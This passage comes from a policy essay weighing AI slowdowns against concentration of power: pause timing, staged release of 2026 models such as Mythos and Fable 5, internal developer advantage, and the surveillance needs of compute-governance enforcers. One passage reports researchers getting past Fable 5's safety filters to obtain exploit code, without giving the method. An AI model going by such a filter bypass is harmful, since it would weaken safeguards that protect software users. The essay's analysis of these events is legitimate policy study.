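where p is the risk today, r is the continuous yearly rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the result is negative, the model recommends no delay.

If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months using Bostrom's estimate of the current death rate, 2.5% a year (one death per 40 person-years), and more than eleven years using Carlsmith's, 0.75%. Carlsmith says he hasn't fully worked out why their figures differ but thinks Bostrom's is too high. Carlsmith's seems better for a delay of a year or two, because it matches the share of people who actually die each year. It would understate how many people would die during a delay of several decades, because today's young people would grow old in that time.

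In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is usually to pause for months or a few years once highly capable AI exists. In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that he left out other important factors, including what would be best for reducing existential risk overall. Carlsmith considers ignoring future people in this context "a morally glaring omission". In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the support for faster AI in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

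A similar test works for power. Another year of pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of irreversible control overall, and by enough to justify delaying AI's benefits. The pause could add to that risk if someone abuses power during it or if the lead passes to someone worse. To weigh the risk against the delay, somebody must judge how much extra risk of permanent tyranny they would accept to get new medicines a year sooner, and reasonable people will disagree.

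The numbers below are invented to show how the test works. All are in percentage points of risk.

| Year of pause | Risk removed by new checks | Risk added by abuse | Risk added by a lost lead | Cost of postponed benefits | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1.4 |

The pause should end after two years, even though new checks would still remove some risk in a third year. By then the easiest reforms will be in place, officials will have had more time to abuse their emergency powers, and rivals who never paused will be closer to catching up.

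Real checks seldom arrive so evenly. If all five points of risk removed in the first two years came from one law that took two years to pass, the pause would produce a loss of 1.3 points in the first year and a gain of 3.2 in the second. The total would still be 1.9, but anyone who judged the pause after twelve months would end it before the gain came. The test therefore has to cover the period up to the next date on which something useful might happen.

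Looking ahead also gives supporters an excuse to continue the pause, because they can always say that the law will pass next year. A fixed end date that only a legislative vote could extend would help, because supporters would have to explain what they had done with the time. The people who hold power during the pause should not be the ones who estimate the risk of abuse, because a president with emergency authority over AI, for example, is unlikely to report that the authority has become too dangerous to keep.

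### The jump at the end

Unused methods can pile up while large training runs are on hold, as Lifland warned, and so can chips. Karnofsky feared that a partial pause might end in "extraordinarily fast progress", with a more intense international race than if nobody had paused. The pause could end because developers found a way round the rules, or because people decided that its supporters had raised a false alarm. Bostrom adds that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

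Suppose a ban on large training runs lasts two years. Each year, companies double their chips and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds. The first run after the ban would then be equivalent to one 36 times as large as the last run before it. Without the ban, that progress would have been spread over two years, and courts and regulators could have learned from several models along the way. The company with the most chips would probably benefit first. A legislature that had spent the pause writing rules for the old models might find those rules out of date within weeks.

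The usual reply is that governments can lift limits in steps. Karnofsky preferred a series of small increases, each followed by another pause if necessary, possibly for decades. Carlsmith also thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He wants standards that apply at every stage, with a realistic way for developers to meet them and move on.

Raising the limit in steps would give each check a chance to work on slightly stronger AI before the next increase. But the limit has to rise faster than ordinary progress to clear the backlog, because chips and methods keep improving in the meantime. In the example above, ordinary progress is sixfold a year, so a limit that rose sixfold a year would leave the 36-fold backlog unchanged, and a slower rise would let it grow. Clearing the backlog in two years would require a sixfold increase every six months,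 which is twice the ordinary pace.

A lasting backlog makes every exception more valuable. A company that was exempt from the limit, or secretly broke it, could make the whole 36-fold jump while its competitors waited. Restricting chip production and research during the pause would keep the backlog small, but the enforcer would need to watch far more people and places.

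## Does releasing AI in stages spread power or keep it with the developer?

Unlike compute caps and pauses, staged deployment slows the spread of AI but not its development. A developer finishes a model and then opens it to one group after another. Its own staff use the model first, often for weeks or months. Selected partners get access next, usually with conditions on how they may use it, followed by paying customers and the general public. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with enough chips can run a copy.

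A developer keeps control of a model until it publishes the weights. Before then, it can change the terms or switch the model off, even after opening it to the general public. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a good reason not to publish those of a dangerous model. But withholding the weights of the best models also means that most people can use them only for as long as the developer lets them.

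OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It released a small version in February, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, considers the caution reasonable because OpenAI didn't know what effect the model would have. In 2026 developers instead gave their strongest models to a few chosen organisations, which does much more to change who holds power than giving most people the same weaker model first, as OpenAI did in 2019.

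### Time to fix things first

The best argument for releasing AI in stages comes from computer security. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. If everyone had received the model at once, criminals could have started looking for such flaws as soon as the people who fix them. Anthropic gave it first to organisations that maintain important software, under Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Flaws take longer to check and repair than to find, so a head start is useful.

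Staging can also give legislators and the public something specific to object to. Mythos changed the mood in Congress when hardly anyone could use it, but only because it had been announced. If a company delayed an equally capable model for just as long but kept it secret, Congress would have nothing to react to.

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity on the blog Windows on Theory, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, although attackers may adopt it sooner. He would put at least as much effort into getting AI to defenders, especially hospitals and city halls that cannot afford security staff, as into keeping it from attackers. If he is right, a short delay in wide release is useful, but a long one leaves out many of the people who most need protection.

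### Same pace, different delays

Slowing release without slowing development widens the gap between the AI a developer has and the AI everyone else can use. Suppose two developers, Swift and Careful, each finish a new model every four months, starting in month 0. Each model is twice as capable as the last. Swift releases each model one month after finishing it, and Careful releases each model after nine months.

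| Month | Newest model inside both companies | Swift's newest public model | Careful's newest public model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | None yet |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | None yet |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 13 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 17 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

From month 9 onwards, Careful's staff have a model at least four times as capable as the one its customers use, and eight times as capable in the month before each release. Swift's staff have the same model as their customers for three months out of every four, and one twice as capable in the fourth. Careful may well be doing more to prevent cybercrime, but it also has much more of the exclusive access that Forethought's researchers fear could help someone stage a coup.

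Careful's secrecy does little harm while outsiders can use Swift's models instead. The danger is greater if every leading developer waits, or if the one that waits is far ahead. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It meant this as a warning about attackers, but the forecast is reassuring for anyone worried about one company having such a model to itself.

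Slowing development as well would shrink the gap. If Careful finished a model only once every twelve months and still waited nine months to release it, its staff would never be more than twice as far ahead of the public.

### Who got access in 2026

Developers and the American government both made decisions of this kind in 2026.

| Model | Who could use it | Who chose them | Outside check on the choice |
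|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations from April, about 200 from June | Anthropic | White House objections, but no announced appeal for applicants |
| Fable 5 | The public from 9 June, no customers from 12 June, the public again from 1 July | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department | Private talks between the two |
| GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners at first | The government approved them | None beyond OpenAI's public complaints |
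| GPT-6 Astra with full hacking abilities | A small group of testers | OpenAI | No law required outside approval |

Anthropic chose the first Mythos users itself. Its system card for the model (a technical report on a model and its risks) states that Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to restrict the release. *Project Glasswing* (2026), also from Anthropic, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. These choices made sense for protecting as many people as possible, but they also gave some of the world's most powerful companies a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy.

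The broader June expansion added about 150 organisations, some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that most of its partners were organisations where a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether it had applied its own standard fairly. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for access for two months. A security firm without access may lose customers to one that has it.

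The White House also tried to influence the list. In late April it opposed a plan to expand access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* adds that officials feared new users would leave too little computing power for the government's own use of Mythos. The National Security Agency was among the existing users. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power. Five weeks later, it announced a larger expansion after talks with the government. If the reports are right, officials were deciding who else could have a defensive tool while the government was itself a customer competing for it.

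Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing. In October it instead expanded its own vetting programme into three levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later model that is still available only to vetted organisations. The model's starting price is about a third of Mythos Preview's, so the main obstacle for many defenders is now probably getting permission. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers to need tools like these.

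### How the government suspended Fable 5

Fable 5 was a different kind of staged release. It uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but filters block risky requests about hacking and biology and pass them to an older model. This is probably the best form of staging for spreading power, because the public gets most of the new model's abilities right away. However, the filters also block some legitimate security work.

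Three days after the release, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The department's letter cited national security but gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

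The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had got past Fable's filters and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that every other model the company tested could write equivalent code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. This is the company's account of its own case, but if it is accurate, the order removed very little danger.

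The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to important future models and to provide staff and computing power for testing them.

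For almost three weeks, the public had no access to either model, but the order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using both. A government that wants to limit a developer's power can increase it by restricting only the developer's customers.

### Approval without rules

The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the long-term default. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Sam Altman thought extensive safety tests were reasonable but disliked "the government picking the customers". An executive order from early June had set up only voluntary checks before release, but because Fable 5 had been switched off, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

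Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for federal AI rules, calls this a de facto licensing scheme in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". "Regularly" may be too strong, since few cases are publicly known. But the complaint about criteria seems fair, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also concludes that American approval has no set process. A developer cannot prove it has met an unwritten standard, and officials can treat a friendly company more leniently without visibly breaking a rule.

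ARI would let named senior officials halt a dangerous model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the Fable order would have expired on Monday evening unless the government had gone to court. A judge could then have asked why officials had singled out Fable if older models could do the same thing. The government could still have acted on Friday night, so the safeguard would have slowed it very little.

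OpenAI decided who could use the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. In September it classed the model as "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its own safety framework, and restricted those abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Astra before release with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, according to The Next Web. So at least one public body knew what the model could do without those filters, but it could not overrule OpenAI's choice of users.

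### What a developer can do with a model nobody else has

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. Before giving them access, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first, to check that the model would not damage its internal systems. The review covered what the model might do by itself, not deliberate misuse by an employee. As thezvi points out, Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws that Mythos found to attack other people's computers, though there is no sign that it did.

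Developers can also use a new model to build the next one. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, taken before the public knew Mythos existed, the median respondent estimated that the model multiplied their output by about four. People often misjudge their own productivity, and more output does not always mean faster progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck.

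Suppose AI makes half of the work four times as fast and does nothing for the other half. The whole job would take 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the original time, making it 1.6 times as fast. Over six weeks of exclusive use, the developer would do nearly ten weeks' work. That would add less than a month to its lead, but the developer could gain a similar amount with each new model, and more if AI also learned to do the reviewing.

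Anthropic's later figures suggest AI is taking on more than coding. In September the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason for some caution. For the company's June figures, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gave a higher share of code written by Claude than The Next Web did.

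OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also counts 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this measures how much work the company hands to AI, not how many researchers AI could replace.

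OpenAI's spending is another hint of what early access is worth. The median researcher there used about $150 of AI a day in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that the sharp rise in late July came when staff got the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it for more than a month before any customer did. Spending four times as much doesn't necessarily produce four times the value, but OpenAI evidently thought the model was worth using heavily.

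Both companies report these figures about themselves, and both have reason to impress investors. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures came out on the same weekend that its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. That makes simple boasting a less likely explanation, although warning that a product is powerful can also attract investors.

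In one of Anthropic's scenarios, which the company thinks it is already heading towards, firms of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If the developer alone had AI that good, it could produce more legal arguments, lobbying material and security research than the agencies and newspapers trying to check it.

### When staging would help

Staged deployment would do more to spread power if it limited internal use as well as release. ARI's proposal counts a developer's own use of a model as deployment and applies the same safety standards to it, but many proposals focus on release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, contrasts OpenAI's proposal for a federal evaluator that could not block a release with Anthropic's proposal for one that could. Anthropic's version offers better protection against a dangerous product. But if it covered only release, a developer whose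 model failed the test could keep using it internally while everyone else waited.

A limit on internal use would have to go beyond the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, which covers only AI research. A broader rule might let a company test a new model for safety and fix its faults, but not use it for anything else until outside reviewers also had access to it. Enforcing this would require reliable records of what staff asked the model to do and someone outside the company to read them.

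Outsiders also need to know what a developer has. ARI wants the largest developers to tell the federal government every quarter how much of their AI research they have automated, and to report major changes within four business days. The government would publish only one combined report a year. If AI capability doubles every four months, it would have doubled three times before the public saw some of that information. Khan also warns that developers could hide almost anything from published reports by calling it a trade secret, and suggests that they file a complete version with a regulator.

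The bodies that check developers and governments need early access to the models. In the example above, Careful could give auditors and legislative staff each model after one month, even if the public had to wait nine. Those reviewers would then be no further behind Careful than Swift's customers are behind Swift. They usually wouldn't need dangerous features. For example, a newspaper or a congressional committee can search thousands of pages of contracts with a model that can't be used to hack into a bank.

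So far, much of the special access has gone to the executive branch. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic has placed about six engineers inside the NSA, and the company's promises after the Fable order were to "designated government partners". This access helps agencies find dangerous flaws, but it could also give a president better AI than the people meant to hold the president to account. Barak notes that Congress and the courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive, and wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models too. Early access would spread power most if it included people whom neither the developer nor the president can dismiss.

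## Could whoever enforces a slowdown become the concentrated power?

A slowdown that binds companies and countries against their will needs an enforcer. The more valuable advanced AI becomes, the harder people will try to evade the limits, and the stronger the enforcer will have to be. Some critics think such an enforcer would be a worse danger than the one the slowdown removes.

Many of these critics take the risks of AI seriously. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 debate among forecasters, activists and people concerned with the long-term future. They all thought AI was dangerous, but disagreed about whether a pause was possible and would help.

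Opponents of a global pause argue that countries would be tempted to cheat, because one that kept developing AI while others stopped could become enormously rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, although the rewards for being one are much smaller. A pause lasting decades would therefore probably need something like a world government, which might have to go to war with countries that refused to join. As AI became cheaper to build, that government would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of computers and stop people from sharing ideas. It could then use the same tools against anyone who tried to replace it, which could lead to permanent tyranny.

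They also doubt that a temporary pause would stay temporary. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, after the Fukushima accident, was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, so an enforcer could always find a reason to extend a pause. One opponent estimated a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He would accept even a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of that.

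In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj makes a similar argument about computing power. Whoever controlled the world's supply of AI chips would have great power over everyone who needs them. Creating that position is especially dangerous while democracies are weakening, because leaders are then more likely to use it to make their own power permanent. The writer, who advised the American government on chip export controls and still supports some, thinks this risk is probably larger than the one drastic controls would prevent.

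The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on how AI could make people economically irrelevant, discusses a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for a global body to control AI training. Even if individual countries objected, this body would decide who may train any model with more than a billion parameters, which is fewer than GPT-2 had. PauseAI concedes that centralising AI could create "a single point of failure, which human greed and stupidity could take advantage of".

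These arguments are much stronger against a worldwide halt lasting decades than against a two-year limit in one country. Their strength against anything in between depends on what the enforcer has to do.

### What enforcement involves

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) give a fairly full list. Both papers are by people who want governments to be able to halt AI.

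An enforcer first has to know where the chips are. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving every advanced chip a cryptographic identity at the factory. A central registry would record its owner, location, declared purpose and every transfer. Factories would report how many chips they made, and inspectors would compare those reports with shipping records. Cloud companies would check the identity of customers renting a large amount of computing power, log those customers' use and report anything suspicious.

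The enforcer also has to know what the chips are doing. Inspectors could visit data centres, sometimes without warning, and leave cameras behind. Chips could also enforce the limit themselves through what the paper calls offline licensing. Each chip would be allowed a set number of operations, then stop or slow down sharply until the authority issued a new licence. A version that relies on firmware, a chip's built-in basic software, might be ready within a year, but a well-funded owner could tamper with it or forge licences. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years.

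Finally, the enforcer has to punish people who break the rules. It could fine them, prosecute them, seize their chips or bar them from buying more. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that governments might even restrict offenders' electricity or internet connections. A state that throws out the inspectors is harder to punish. Carlsmith thinks any agreement may need to be backed by the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes, which would carry a risk of war.

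Licensing chips comes closest to a way of actually pausing AI development, but it also gives critics the most to worry about. An authority that can refuse a licence to a secret weapons project can also refuse one to a newspaper, a university or an opposition party. It would not need to send the police, because the chips would stop working unless it renewed their licences.

Supporters of chip controls often compare them with controls on uranium. thedavidsj replies that uranium has only two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, and a government can make sure it goes into power stations without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so controlling their use means watching the users. thedavidsj spent months looking for a way to detect only dangerous computing while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably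 isn't one. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more hopeful about sealing each chip in a box with a small supervising processor, which could prove that the chip had obeyed a limit without revealing what it computed, though no such device is ready to use.

The privacy problem is small while the limit is so high that only a few dozen data centres could exceed it, because inspectors can leave everybody else alone, but the problem grows as the limit falls.

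The most intrusive tools may be ready first, so a government that started in a hurry could track people long before it could reliably track chips. Barnett and colleagues grade each measure by how much technical work it still needs. They put tracking the location and affiliations of important researchers in the top category, where no technological hurdle remains, and chips that report their own location in the bottom one, for technology that lacks working prototypes.

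Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are a "significant expansion of international governmental authority", but argue that waiting would require even more invasive ones. They suggest studying last resorts that include shutting down parts of the electricity grid if a system had already spread to ordinary computers. Acting early may avoid that, but it doesn't make the powers granted for early action safe.

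### Why the enforcer's job keeps growing

As methods improve, an enforcer that wants to keep the same level of AI out of reach has to watch smaller and smaller sites. Suppose, using invented site counts, that 20 sites have at least 100,000 AI chips, and that the count rises tenfold each time that threshold drops tenfold. If the number of chips needed falls by two-thirds each year, the number of sites to watch triples each year.

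| Years after the limit begins | Chips needed | Sites to watch |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 60 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 180 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 540 |
| 5 | 410 | 4,900 |

Inspectors would deal with a few of the world's richest companies in the first year, but by the fifth they would be visiting universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

It could go much further. One opponent of a long pause estimates, from the computing a human brain does, that about 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much computing cost roughly $1 million in 2023, and about 80 H100s could do it in a year. Nobody knows how to train such a system with so little computing, and it may take decades to find out. But the price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the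 increase within seven to ten years. Stopping work on better chips would prevent this, but the enforcer would then have to police the chip industry as well.

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from DeepMind, Google's AI company, in which training worked about as well with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between processors. Inspectors who look only for very large buildings could miss a distributed run.

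Eventually the enforcer would have to control research itself. The measures Barnett and colleagues list include banning some lines of research and monitoring researchers' computers. They hope to exempt home computers, but say this may be impossible if dangerous models have spread or need very little computing power. Carlsmith thinks a surveillance system able to rule out secret research would be "extremely scary in itself", much more so than controls on chips. He is less worried about a government policing its own territory, since governments already ban some research on chemical and biological weapons and a serious ban deters most people. It is much harder to be sure that a rival government isn't running a secret project.

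He still thinks that a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years just by limiting computing power. If he is right, a pause of a few years could be enforced by inspecting data centres, while one lasting decades would probably require watching people, so the tyranny objection applies mainly to long pauses.

### Approving AI without building it

Carlsmith worries less about domestic regulation because a regulator can stop or allow AI development without having any AI of its own. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and several companies can still manufacture them.

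AI regulation could work the same way. A company that wanted to train a more capable model would give the regulator a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe. The regulator would see the company's secrets but would have rules and staff to keep them from competitors. If it approved, the company would build the model and keep control of it. The regulator could abuse its power to refuse, as the vague American approvals of 2026 suggest, but it would not have an AI workforce to help it take over the country. The companies would also remain separate and could keep each other in check.

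This arrangement breaks down between rival states. Suppose the United States wants an international body to approve its next model. The safety case may reveal how American developers train their models, and some of the body's staff will be Chinese or might secretly work for China. American officials will assume that the secrets will leak, Chinese officials will assume the same about their own, and there is no neutral party that both governments trust with their secrets. Leaked methods would also help any covert project that inspectors had missed, so each approval could shorten how long the limits work.

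Governments could respond by sharing all their AI secrets. The leading country would then give up its advantage in methods, which its security agencies would hate. Once every government knew the same secrets, they would also have less reason to run separate projects and might merge them into one, an idea supporters sometimes compare to CERN, the European physics laboratory. A single AI project would have no rival able to check its models for hidden loyalties, and whoever ran it would control the strongest AI in the world.

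One country could instead approve its own AI and forbid everyone else's. It would not have to share its secrets, but it would need enough power to make its rivals obey. Carlsmith discusses a 2024 essay in which Amodei imagined a coalition of democracies using AI to gain military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Such a coalition could also enforce safety rules, but it would then be both the regulator and the strongest competitor, unlike an aviation authority, which does not compete with the airlines it regulates.

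A halt with no approvals avoids this problem, because inspectors can count chips or confirm that a data centre is idle without learning how anyone trains a model. The simplest kind of international slowdown may therefore concentrate power less than one that lets safe development continue. But a halt includes no agreed way to restart development. Carlsmith thinks this is a serious flaw, because a halt probably can't last for decades and needs a safe way to end. He suggests that AI-assisted inspection might let a body check a safety case without exposing the secrets in it, but he doesn't claim to know how.

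### What nuclear inspectors could see and compel

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are secretly making nuclear weapons. It works alongside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined. Its inspectors visit declared sites, install cameras, keep accounts of nuclear material and test for traces of undeclared work. Al Ramiah and colleagues credit the agency with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities in the early 2000s and finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s.

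But the IAEA can't force a country to stop. It reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and three years later it tested a nuclear weapon. The agency is too weak to become a tyrant or to stop a government that is prepared to accept isolation.

Any member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can request a surprise inspection of another member it suspects of cheating, a power that would also be useful for AI. This lets the countries with most to fear from a secret programme ask for a search, instead of leaving the choice to the organisation's officials. The organisation has verified the destruction of virtually all declared chemical weapons, but it too depends on governments and the Security Council to punish serious violations.

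In 1946 the United States proposed a much stronger body in the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and licensed and inspected the rest. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, so the plan failed.

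The Baruch authority would have been both the enforcer and the only organisation allowed to do the dangerous work, much like a single global AI project. States rejected that plan and later accepted an inspector that depends on them to act on its findings. Rivals today would probably make the same choice about AI. That should reassure people who fear a world government, but it also means enforcement would fail whenever a great power protected a violator.

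An AI inspectorate would also have a harder job than the IAEA, because the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year and the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. If the treaty allowed inspectors to examine only sites above a fixed size, they would miss more relevant sites every year. If they could lower the threshold themselves, they would gain new powers without anyone voting for them. Requiring member states to approve each reduction would be slower but safer.

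### Would the safeguards survive?

Supporters of a slowdown point out that AI may concentrate power without any enforcer. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the Windows on Theory blog, warns that this could be the "default path", because only a few organisations can afford the largest systems. The risk with an enforcer therefore has to be compared with the risk without one. Nobody has good estimates of either, but invented numbers can illustrate the comparison. Suppose unrestrained development has a 10% chance of ending in permanent tyranny, and a slowdown would halve that if the enforcer behaved well. If the enforcer had a 3% chance of seizing lasting control, the total risk would fall to about 8%. If it had an 8% chance, the total would rise to about 13%.

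The comparison also depends on whether the enforcer obeys its own limits. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), from the research and teaching group fast.ai, warns that if AI is powerful enough to be a catastrophic threat, restricting the models themselves could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. That danger is greatest if officials keep the models they deny to everyone else, and much smaller if the enforcer has inspectors but not the best AI.

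Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight of the enforcer among independent bodies, setting expiry dates for its powers and requiring transparency. These measures would not restrain an enforcer that had already decided to keep its powers.

Requiring several bodies to agree before anyone can switch off chips could help a great deal. Suppose a shutdown needs the agreement of any three of five bodies, and a would-be autocrat has a 20% chance of capturing each one. If those chances are independent, the autocrat has about a 6% chance of capturing at least three, compared with 20% for a single body. But if one president appoints the heads of all five, the chances are linked and the risk could be close to 20% again. The bodies therefore need to be appointed by different people and funded separately. Rival governments are probably the most independent bodies available, though they are also the most likely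 to block action against a friend.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. But under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. An expiry date does little if the person who holds the power can extend it alone. The Intelligence Curse notes that Marxist-Leninist theory promised a temporary dictatorship that would eventually make the state unnecessary. Stalin instead used that concentrated power to rule more harshly, and the state had no incentive to fade away.

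Offline licensing makes expiry even harder, because chips that need regular licences would all stop if the licensing authority disappeared, so everyone would have a reason to keep it. A better design would make the chips' limits lapse on a fixed date unless several legislatures sign an extension. An enforcer that wanted to keep its powers would then have to replace the chips instead of just ignoring a law. This works only if the enforcer can't change the date through a firmware update, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would have the governing body authorise such updates. With a fixed date, would-be violators would also know how long they have to wait.

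Published rules and appeals to a court protect against ordinary favouritism, especially if the rules are as easy to check as a compute limit. Narrow rules also make capturing the regulator less useful, because its officials have fewer decisions to sell or distort. These safeguards can't fully prevent an agency from exaggerating the danger to justify its existence, but they require it to give reasons that others can test.

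However, courts have no troops, so an enforcer that controls the police or the army can ignore a ruling. The ruling may still help if it convinces officials and soldiers that an order is illegal and that their colleagues will refuse it too. Between states, a ruling is unlikely to help even that much, since no international court can compel the United States or China to obey.

Divided keys and limits that lapse automatically are therefore the safeguards most likely to work against an enforcer that wants to stay in power, because they put practical obstacles in its way. They have to be in place before enforcement begins. Expiry clauses that depend on the enforcer's cooperation would probably fail, as would court orders that no one is willing to carry out.

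A more resilient society would also need less enforcement. The Intelligence Curse recommends measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring wastewater for new diseases. It predicts that governments would seize sweeping powers after a disaster, so preventing disasters would remove their excuse for doing so.

### Which slowdowns need the strongest enforcer?

This ranking orders slowdowns by how much enforcement power they need, from least to most. It assumes that the enforcer seriously tries to catch cheats.

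| Slowdown | What the enforcer must see | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses or delays a release | Nothing | Nothing |
| One country requires staged release | Models and company records | Fine or sue a few companies |
| One country caps training or research compute | How large data centres use their chips | Stop a training run or seize chips |
| Major powers stop making new AI chips | A few dozen factories | Close factories and punish states that reopen them |
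| Rival states halt large training runs for a few years | Chip sales and large data centres in every member state | Punish states that cheat or expel inspectors |
| Rival states jointly approve each new model | The same, plus developers' secrets | Decide which AI anyone may build, perhaps through one project |
| The world halts AI development and research for decades | Small groups of chips and researchers' work | Police individuals everywhere and coerce states that refuse |

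A global halt to chip production would be less intrusive than its scale suggests, because nobody would have to inspect what existing chips were doing. Barnett and colleagues argue that rival states could easily verify the halt for themselves, since chip factories are large, expensive and fragile. But the companies and governments that already own the most chips would keep their advantage, because newcomers could not catch up by buying more.

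Any international slowdown that one country imposed by force would belong near the bottom of the table, even if its rules were modest, because that country would need to overpower all the others.

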